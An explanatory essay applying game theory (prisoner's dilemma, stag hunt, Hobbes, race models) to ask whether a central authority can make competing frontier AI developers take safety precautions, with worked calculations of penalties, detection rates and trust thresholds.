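# Can a central authority secure cooperation among self-interested AI developers?

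## Why would AI developers who want safety fail to provide it on their own?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Leading figures at several of these companies have warned that criminals could use such models for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and that people could lose control of the models altogether. Guarding against these dangers requires testing, research and sometimes a delayed release, all of which take time that a rival can use to get ahead. A company may therefore sincerely want every developer to take care and still skimp on its own precautions. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

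A common proposal is to put AI developers under a central authority, meaning any body to which several developers answer on safety. Whether that would help depends on why they fail to cooperate without one.

In 2026, the developers began to describe their own position in these terms. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. (Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.) The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from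 slowing down alone.

Anthropic's earlier safety policy promised to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the retreat from that promise by a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now has one list of steps it expects to take regardless of competitors and a more ambitious list for the whole industry. It aims to follow the second list where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

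### A game for two companies

A small model shows how this happens. Companies A and B are building similar AI systems, and each must choose between taking care and rushing. The illustrative numbers below stand for everything a company values in an outcome, including profit.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

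If company B takes care, company A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and nothing by taking care. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore rush and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing is defection and taking care is cooperation. It can arise even when neither company is reckless or misinformed. Trust wouldn't help, because A gains by rushing even if it is sure that B will take care.

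The game changes if the payoff for rushing while the other company takes care falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because large customers refuse to buy from a company that skipped the tests its rival passed. If B takes care, A now gets 3 by taking care and 2 by rushing. If B rushes, A still gets 1 by rushing and 0 by taking care. A's best choice is therefore to do whatever B does. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. It has two stable outcomes, one where both companies take care and one where both rush, because neither company can gain by changing course alone.

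Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on how much the developers trust each other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B taking care. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from taking care and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from rushing, so A does better by taking care when *p* exceeds one half. If *p* is 0.75, for example, care yields 2.25 and rushing 1.75; if *p* is 0.25, care yields 0.75 and rushing 1.25. In the original game, care yields 3*p* and rushing 3*p* + 1, so A does better by rushing however much it trusts B.

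A body that could only show each company what the other was doing might therefore solve the second game, but it would be useless in the first.

### Hobbes on promises without an enforcer

Even in the easier game, the players need a reason to trust each other. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument that only a power able to punish can provide one. He starts from the premise that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in league with others. Nobody is therefore strong enough to be safe alone.

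In his fourteenth chapter, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argues that without a common power, each person judges what his own survival requires and has a right to anything that might serve it, even another person's body. Nobody can be secure while that right lasts. It is therefore a rule of reason that everyone should seek peace and give up the right to all things, provided that others do too. Nobody is obliged to give it up alone, because doing so would make him prey to the others.

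Up to this point Hobbes's people are playing an assurance game, in which each is willing to cooperate if the rest are. Cooperation fails because somebody has to go first. In a covenant, his word for an agreement that leaves at least one side to perform later, whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because he has no assurance that the other will follow. Words alone are too weak to restrain ambition and avarice, so any reasonable suspicion is enough to void the agreement. Hobbes finds only two things that might make people keep their word. One is pride in keeping it, which he thinks is too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth or command. The other is fear of the consequences of breaking it.

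Hobbes concludes in the fifteenth chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, that covenants hold only under a power that can compel all parties equally, by a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach". Once such a power exists, whoever performs first has no good reason to be afraid, and so must perform. In the two-company game, this power lowers the payoff for a breach from 4 to below 3, and because both companies know this, each can also trust the other more.

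Hobbes then answers an objector, the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to keep promises when that pays and to break them when it doesn't, above all when the breach would win him enough power that he need not fear anyone's anger. Hobbes confines his reply to cases in which the other party has already performed or a power exists to enforce the bargain. He argues that breaking a promise in such cases is a foolish bet, even if it happens to turn out well. Nobody survives without allies, he adds, and a man who thinks it reasonable to cheat them can join or stay in an alliance only through their error, which he cannot sensibly count on. Nor can a rebel reasonably expect to seize the crown, and his success would teach others to try the same.

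This answer works well against a cheat whom others will find out and who still needs partners. It is weaker against a developer that could secretly drop its safety tests, and weaker still against one that expects its next model to put it beyond the reach of competitors, which is roughly the Foole's own case. The analogy is also limited because companies already live under courts and statutes, so their position resembles Hobbes's state of nature only where they promise one another more care than the law demands.

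### Five things that make cooperation likelier

Most industries reward speed, but most do not race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, uses drug companies as an example. They also benefit from being early to market, but customers, courts and regulators make them bear much of the cost of an unsafe product. Each of these pressures is weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a neural network is, and even its developer may struggle to. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would exceed any company's ability to pay. Meanwhile, the first company to build a system may lock in customers and secure scarce chips, data and researchers.

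Askell and colleagues name five factors that raise a company's incentive to cooperate, by which they mean taking acceptable care while competing on everything else. Each factor corresponds to one number in the game.

| Factor | Place in the game | Change that favours care |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p*, the chance that the rival takes care | up |
| Shared upside | 3, when both take care | up |
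| Low exposure | 0, for taking care while the rival rushes | up |
| Low advantage | 4, for rushing while the rival takes care | down |
| Shared downside | 1, when both rush | down |

If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four payoffs in the order of the table, a company should take care when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a companion article for general readers, gives examples from older industries. Lead solder is an example of low exposure. Electronics makers had to give it up to sell in the European Union, so a manufacturer that kept using it did little damage to those that complied. USB connectors are an example of low advantage, because a maker that departs from the standard gains nothing when its plugs fit hardly any device. The example of shared downside is the reactor accident at Three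 Mile Island, which hurt the whole American nuclear industry. The industry responded by creating and funding its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

The five factors are not interchangeable. If the payoff for mutual care rises from 3 to 5, or the payoff for rushing alone falls from 4 to 2, A does better by taking care once its trust in B passes one half. Raising only the payoff for taking care alone, say from 0 to 2, leads A to take care if B rushes but still to rush if B takes care, so more trust in B makes A *less* careful. Askell and colleagues set such cases aside. Protection against exposure starts to help once rushing alone no longer has an advantage over mutual care. With the payoff for rushing alone already cut to 2, raising the payoff for taking care alone from 0 to one half lowers the trust required from one half to one third.

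Trust and payoffs also reinforce each other. A company that shows more trust in a rival gives the rival reason to return it, and a visible loss of trust spreads in the same way. The paper acknowledges that its game leaves out differences in how much care companies take, unintentional defection, and agreements too vague to distinguish a breach from compliance.

### Four kinds of authority and three jobs

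There are four main kinds of central authority. A state regulator has government power to inspect, fine, block or prosecute. A standards body writes technical standards, which specify how companies should build, test or manage something and are usually voluntary. A self-regulatory organisation, such as the nuclear inspectorate, makes and enforces rules for an industry that funds and partly runs it, often with oversight from a state agency. A coordinating institution brings developers together, collects their pledges and reports on who keeps them, but has no power to command them.

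Any of these might do up to three jobs. The first is to *inform*, which means finding out what each developer is doing and telling the others. This raises *p* if they learn that their rivals are taking care. The second is to *coordinate* by settling what counts as care and from what date, so that companies willing to match one another follow the same standard. The third is to *punish* rushing. If every developer that rushed were certain to be fined 2, the payoffs for rushing would fall from 4 to 2 and from 1 to −1, and care would be the better choice whatever the rival did, though real penalties are never so certain. A regulator can in principle do all three jobs. Standards bodies mostly coordinate, and a self-regulator's ability to punish depends on how much its members need to belong.

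The three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) combines informing, coordination and compulsion. The first step provides information through embedded evaluators. These outside assessors would have continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff, and would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that parts of this are legally difficult and would need government support. The third step would attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei also calls on governments to compel every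 frontier developer to take the first step.

An obvious objection is that the leader of a race should not set its speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Hobbes's argument in *Of Other Laws of Nature* supports this doubt. He wrote that nobody is a fit arbitrator in his own cause, and that nobody should accept an arbitrator who stands to profit from one side's victory.

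### Which game are the developers playing?

Journalists and many developers speak of a prisoner's dilemma, but most of what they cite fits an assurance game equally well. A company that says "we would slow down if the others did" is describing an assurance game, if it means it. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, because it also gains when its rivals slow down. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, raised this doubt in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He observed that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Such lobbying is better evidence of which game a company is in than any statement, because a company that wanted only assurance about its rivals should welcome audits that bind them all.

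The argument from China is also ambiguous. Axios reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the game's terms, Bessent was claiming that *p* is close to zero and exposure is enormous, which makes rushing the best reply in both games. The remark doesn't show what the United States would do if it could be sure that China would pause.

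Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and the collapse of democratic checks at home. If both governments see this, each prefers mutual restraint even to winning. The race is then a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, in which each side holds back if it trusts the other enough to do the same. They add that the worse mutual racing is, the less trust restraint requires. In the two-company game, if the payoff for racing alone is 2 instead of 4, lowering the payoff for mutual racing from 1 to 0.25 cuts the necessary trust from one half to one fifth. Checks on compliance could then be far from perfect and still be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It presents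 the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that supporters of racing overrate the prize and overlook how much racing provokes the other side to race.

All this depends on each player believing in the danger and believing that the other side does too. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. In that case, a government intent on survival would build it.

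Developers may have no common interest in safety at all, a possibility that talk of dilemmas tends to hide. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, each round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, while a lone unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe rival 0.6. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Unsafe play is best for each player and for both together, so they have nothing to cooperate about. The dilemma appears only when the risk of losing everything builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect a total of 59. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss, which is less than 59 once the risk passes about 13 per cent. Below that level, an authority that imposed safety would be overruling the developers for the public's sake and could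 not claim to be helping them get what they want.

The most optimistic view is that there need be no race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests built on game theory, includes this case as "No Conflict", one of six standard two-player games alongside the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may be worth little, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and a company with little to gain from speed has little reason to cut corners. Theory should allow for this possibility, but it is hard to believe that it describes 2026, when ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards potentially record-breaking share offerings.

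So the type of game can change with the likelihood of disaster and the time companies have to respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms and shows that racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, pacing is the only one when risk is high, and either can last in between. Companies that interact repeatedly can also reward care and retaliate against rushing, which makes a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt, but very rapid progress takes away their chance to do so.

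Developers may also face different payoffs from one another. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Others in the field clearly do not put it that high. Suppose that company A fears disaster and has the payoffs of the assurance game, while company B does not and still expects a payoff of 4 from rushing while A takes care. B will rush whatever A does. A knows this and rushes too, because it would get 0 from taking care and 1 from rushing. One sceptic is enough to make the others rush, and better information would not help, because A is already right about what B will do. An authority would have to be able to change B's payoffs.

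## How large must a penalty be before safety pays?

A company that doubts the danger will rush whatever its rivals do, so an authority that wants it to take care has to make rushing less profitable. The most direct way is a fine. Suppose the authority has a probability *q* of catching a company that rushes, and fines any company it catches *F*. A company that rushes then pays an average of *qF* in fines, which is the expected penalty.

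In the two-company game, A gains 1 by rushing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B takes care, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. Once the expected penalty, *qF*, exceeds 1, A does better by taking care, whatever it believes about B. The companies then no longer need to trust each other, but both must believe that the authority will carry out its threat.

If the authority catches every offender, any fine above 1 is enough. If it catches one in four, *F* must exceed 4, which is everything A can win by rushing. If it catches one in ten, *F* must exceed 10. The calculation assumes that a company treats a small chance of a large fine as equal to its average cost, which a board that likes taking risks would not.

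### When a company cannot pay

A company cannot pay a fine larger than what it owns. Suppose A owns only what it wins in this game. The table gives A's average payoffs when *q* is 0.25 and the fine is 6, well above the threshold of 4.

| | A takes care | A rushes, no fine | A rushes and can pay in full | A rushes and can pay only from its winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B takes care** | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
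| **B rushes** | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

If A can pay the fine in full, it does better by taking care, whether B takes care or rushes. If A can pay only from its winnings, the result depends on B. When B takes care, the authority can collect at most 4, and A averages 3 from rushing, the same as from taking care. When B rushes too, the authority can collect at most 1, and A averages 0.75 from rushing and 0 from taking care. A fine of 60 or 600 would give the same payoffs, because the authority still couldn't collect more than A had won.

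Better detection solves only part of this problem. Once *q* passes 0.25, A does better to take care if B does too. But if B rushes, A still does better to rush unless detection is certain, because a careful company gets nothing against a rushing rival. The authority has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which A's choice again depends on whether it trusts B to take care. If the authority catches half of all offenders, for example, A takes care only if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do the same.

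A fine can still deter a company that has other assets. If A also owns property worth *w*, the authority can take up to 1 + *w* from it when both companies rush. With *q* at 0.25 and a large enough fine, care becomes the better choice in both rows once *w* exceeds 3. A company with a profitable older business may well own that much, but a start-up that will go bankrupt if it loses the race does not, so the same fine may not deter it. To deter the start-up, the authority needs a penalty that doesn't depend on wealth, such as keeping the product off the market.

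Fines work much better where compliance is cheap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to data protection in India, with illustrative figures in crores of rupees (a crore is ten million). Complying costs a company 10 crore a year. A detected breach costs it a fine of 250 crore and another 100 crore in lost reputation. If the chance of a detected breach is 15 per cent, not complying costs 52.5 crore on average. Complying is cheaper whenever that chance is above 2.9 per cent. The fine is so large compared with the cost of complying that the only doubt is whether the regulator can detect breaches. A frontier developer's position is very different, because taking care also makes it more likely to lose the race.

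### What sets the gain from rushing

The gain from rushing has so far been set at 1. Formal models of technology races instead derive it from the conditions of the race, and so indicate how large a penalty would have to be to make safety the better choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster 0 to everyone, and a rival's success 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but finds a rival's success as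 bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level. But the team already wins with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams therefore choose the safety level at which the gain and the loss balance, *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with *μ*, because when *μ* is higher, capability decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

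The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table shows this chance when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, calculated using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, development is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that discovers it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut corners to stay ahead. Teams that know everyone's capability are generally less safe than teams that know only their own, but they can be safer when skill and enmity both matter little. An authority might do harm by publishing how close each developer is to a breakthrough. The result doesn't cover knowledge of conduct, so it gives no reason to hide which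 developers are taking care.

The model contains no regulator, but a penalty is easy to add to the case where teams know nothing. Suppose a team expects to lose *f* if it drops all its precautions, and proportionately less if it drops some. Complete safety is then stable once *f* reaches *e*/*μ* − 1/*n*. With the values in the table, two teams need no penalty and five need an expected penalty of 0.3. If the authority catches one offender in four, the fine must be 1.2, which is more than a successful AI is worth to the team that builds it. When many teams compete, the required fine can therefore exceed what a company can pay.

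### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when an authority should step in at all. In their model, two companies race over *W* rounds. In each round, a company either takes precautions at a cost of *c* and moves at speed 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*. The companies divide a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize, *B*. A company that always skips precautions has a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and the probability is proportionately lower if it skips them in only some rounds. A company caught skipping precautions loses its share of the market for that round.

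Each company follows one of three strategies: always take care, never take care, or begin with care and then copy its rival's previous move. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies in a simulated population of 100 tend to imitate those that have earned more instead of calculating their best choice.

In a short race, the prize dwarfs the market, and two thresholds matter. Two careful companies each earn half the prize over *W* rounds. Two reckless ones finish *s* times sooner, so they earn *s* times as much per round, but keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. Companies are therefore better off if all of them take care when

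*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether care spreads is another matter. In a population that is half careful and half reckless, a careful company gets half the prize against its own kind and nothing against the others. A reckless company gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a reckless one, and gets it sooner. Imitation therefore favours care only when

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, companies learn to take care without regulation. Below 33 per cent, they take risks and earn more by doing so. Between the two thresholds, companies take risks although all would earn more by being careful. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and conclude that regulation is needed only there. With five companies in each race, the zone extends from 33 to 94 per cent, because a larger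 group is more likely to include a reckless company that beats the rest.

The model's own penalty has no effect in a short race. With Han and colleagues' figures, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4, so losing a share of the market hardly matters. Extending the loss to later rounds does not help either. A fine based on current sales could fail for the same reason if developers are competing for a much larger future prize.

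Suppose instead that the authority could confiscate the prize from any reckless winner it caught. Imitation would then favour care once (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) fell below 1/(3*s*). If the risk of disaster, *r*, is 60 per cent, the share of offenders the authority has to catch, *q*, is 44 per cent. If the risk is 40 per cent, it has to catch 63 per cent, because fewer reckless developers then lose out to disaster.

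The advice reverses in a long race, where the prize is so distant that companies care mainly about each round's market and the speed advantage no longer affects the thresholds. Detection starts to matter, because an offender that is caught loses market share, which is most of what it wanted. With a market worth 4, a cost of care of 1 and no monitoring, companies earn more by all taking care than by all being reckless only when the risk exceeds 50 per cent. But companies that copy their rival's last move can hold out against reckless ones once the risk exceeds 25 per cent. Han and colleagues say that policy should encourage more risk-taking when the risk is between those figures.

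This is strange advice for a technology with, say, a 40 per cent chance of disaster, and it follows from measuring welfare as the developers' average earnings. In a test where disasters also hurt the rival company, both thresholds of the short race stayed the same, but the calculation still left out harm to the public. If a disaster costs outsiders *k* times what the developer stood to win, the lower threshold falls to (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *k*). With *k* at 9, it drops from 33 to about 3 per cent. The upper threshold stays at 78 per cent, since the companies' own incentives have not changed. At nearly every level of risk below that, the developers' interests then conflict with everyone else's.

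### Punishment, reward and over-regulation

Rewards can also change payoffs. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares them with penalties in the short race. Here the companies themselves do the enforcing. A careful company can slow down a reckless rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to share research, or speed up a careful partner by lending staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the company that takes it.

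Punishment works even when it hurts both sides equally. In a race of 100 steps with *s* at 1.5, taking 1 off the speed of both punisher and offender lowers the upper threshold from 78 to 60 per cent. Taking off 1.5, which stops the offender, lowers it to 33 per cent and eliminates the dilemma zone. A reward lowers the threshold only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the recipient gains 3 and the giver loses 1.5, the threshold falls to 44 per cent. Companies that accept such help without returning it always do better than those that give it, so givers stay rare, although they do help careful development spread.

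Punishment, unlike reward, can make companies too cautious. When a sanction burdens the punisher little and the offender heavily, companies take care even at risks below 33 per cent, where all of them would earn more by moving fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They recommend rewards while the risk is unknown, and strong sanctions for technologies that are clearly dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a model of a company that supplies language models to other businesses. Audits and fines lead the company to invest more in safety but reduce its profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies increase both investment and profits but require funding.

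*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) also gives an outside institution the power to punish. If the institution cuts every reckless company's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, those companies become slower than careful ones and lose, no matter how small the risk is. The institution could avoid this by punishing only in the dilemma zone, but it would need to know how dangerous a technology was before anyone had used it.

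An alternative is a voluntary pledge, in which two companies may promise each other before the race to take care. The promise binds only if both make it, and the institution punishes only a company that breaks it, so a company that declines to pledge can rush without penalty. But most careful companies protect themselves by taking care only when their rival has also pledged, and rushing otherwise.

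The original two-company game shows why this can work. A company that pledges and keeps its word gets 3. If it declines to pledge, its rival rushes too, and both get 1. It can no longer get 4 by rushing openly, so its only tempting alternative is to pledge and cheat, which gives it 4 − *qF*. The expected penalty must still exceed 1, but it now applies only to companies that accepted the rule. In the simulations, open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low and careful companies dominate when it is higher, which is best for the developers in each case.

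This result is the most attractive in the series for anyone who fears heavy-handed regulation, but it depends on two conditions that may not hold for frontier AI. The first is that the race harms nobody outside it, because letting companies decline to pledge is harmless only if their risk-taking is harmless too. The second is that companies race in pairs. If five companies have to pledge together, one refusal could release the other four, and Han and colleagues leave larger groups to future work.

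### Two countries and one prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries instead of companies. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a steady or an accelerated pace, and exactly one reaches AGI first. A steady country has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. If either accelerates, both bear a cost, *c*, for the added danger.

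A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*) multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than the shared cost *c*, and in an assurance game, which the report calls a coordination game, if it is smaller. For example, if first place is worth 10 more than second and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 2, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma as long as *c* is below 2.

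In this model, the penalty needed to make a steady pace the better choice can depend on what the rival does. Suppose the gain from accelerating is 2 and the shared cost is 1. If the rival keeps a steady pace, an expected penalty above 1 is enough. If the rival accelerates, both countries bear the shared cost anyway, so the expected penalty must be above 2. A penalty that has to work without trust between the countries must therefore be twice as large. In the two-company game, the two thresholds happened to be the same.

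Abraham and colleagues also let the race continue over many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Countries committed to a steady pace will keep to it if its extra return per round, compared with accelerating alone, is greater than the odds of AGI arriving multiplied by the net gain from acceleration. With a net gain of 1, the extra return must exceed 0.11 if the chance of arrival is 10 per cent, and 1 if the chance is 50 per cent. So restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI comes closer. The threat of retaliation helps while AGI is still far off, provided each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

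The two countries in this model agree on the risks and rewards, and each government directs its companies. Both are large assumptions, as the report partly acknowledges. The model's central inequality is still useful because it shows two ways an authority could reduce the penalty needed. The authority could share the benefits of AGI so that second place is worth more, or make acceleration less likely to bring victory.

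### Rivals who plan ahead

The heads of a few very large companies probably don't make decisions by imitation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models three labs that each calculate how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Getting there earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would destroy every lab's winnings.

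Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the same pace for all three and maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds but keeps all the advantage of arriving sooner, so it accepts another month's delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

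Gan does not include fines, but the equations imply how large they would have to be. A lab would keep to the common pace only if it expected to lose about 2.7 per cent of its payoff for every month it gained by going faster. Over the 51 months between the two schedules, that compounds to roughly three quarters of the payoff. A successful lab could pay this very heavy penalty if detection were certain. If the authority caught only half of offenders, the fine would have to double, to more than the lab could pay.

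These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from an existing scenario and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. If that chance is 25 per cent instead, weaker competition would explain the same speed, and the necessary penalty falls to about 0.5 per cent a month. An authority would therefore have to set fines without knowing the right amount to within a factor of five.

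Here too, the race becomes more dangerous as more labs join. Two racing labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. With three labs, the research share rises to 50 per cent. With four, it reaches 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 per cent. One responsible lab can do little to reduce the risk. If one of three slows to the common pace, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

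Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs work harder on safety. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent, because the labs respond by racing faster.

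A company that looks ahead may also hold back because it fears what its rival will do next. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves without a regulator when the risk is high. The leading firm moves a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and then waits, while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. Racing can still be a stable outcome when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms themselves can.

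Experiments suggest that real people fit neither description very well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players turned to unsafe development when they were losing, much as weak teams gamble in Armstrong and colleagues' model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests language models in the same race, including versions with more than two companies, and finds that they follow more extreme policies than people do. Simulations that use language models to stand in for executives may therefore be misleading.

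Most of these models also give the competitors equal chances of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead models a frontrunner and a laggard, and its formula for the chance of winning shows why a uniform fine does not suit both. Suppose that racing against a cautious rival multiplies a competitor's odds of winning by 2.7. If the rivals are evenly matched, the racer's chance rises from 50 to 73 per cent. A frontrunner's chance might rise only from 90 to 96 per cent, while its laggard's could rise from 10 to 23 per cent. A fine large enough to deter the frontrunner may therefore be too small to deter the laggard, and far too small to deter evenly matched rivals.

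### Weak rules and reluctant regulators

If a large penalty is out of reach, a small one is not always better than nothing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies, one that builds an AI model and another that adapts it, under a rule that sets a minimum level of safety. It shows that a weak minimum can leave the product less safe than no rule at all. A well-chosen minimum can make both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share. The companies gain most when the rule covers both.

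All the penalties so far also assume an authority that enforces the rules regardless of cost. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) drops this assumption by making it costly for regulators to monitor developers and letting them choose not to. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a cost for imposing each punishment and a reward for regulators that catch unsafe developers.

With such a reward, a regulator that gains only from catching offenders has no reason to look for them once everyone complies. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator 1, always reveals rushing, and earns it 5 if the company is rushing. The regulator will inspect only if it expects more than one company in five to be rushing. In the two-company game, a company will rush only if the chance of an inspection is below 1/*F*. The two sides therefore settle where a fifth of companies rush and the regulator inspects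 with probability 1/*F*.

Doubling the fine halves the number of inspections and leaves just as many companies rushing. Cheaper inspections would reduce the rushing, to only one company in ten if each inspection cost 0.5. Paying the regulator for each inspection, whether or not it finds anything, would also reduce it, but then someone has to check that the inspections take place. *Media and responsible AI governance* gives that task to a "commentariat", which can investigate regulators as well as developers.

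## Can an authority find out what developers are doing?

That calculation assumed inspections always reveal rushing, but real inspections sometimes miss it. A fine deters a company only to the extent that it expects to be caught. Trust also depends on detection, because a clean report is weak evidence of compliance if the inspector would probably have missed a breach.

Suppose that A and B are playing the assurance game, so A takes care only if it puts the chance that B is doing so above one half. A starts with a lower estimate, *p*. An inspector then reports that B is taking care. This inspector never makes a false accusation but catches rushing only with probability *d*. By Bayes' rule, A should raise its estimate to *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)), which is above one half when

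*d* > (1 − 2*p*)/(1 − *p*).

The inspector has to catch more than one offender in three if A started at 40 per cent, more than three in four if A started at 20 per cent, and more than eight in nine if A started at 10 per cent. Companies that distrust each other more therefore need inspections that catch a larger share of offenders.

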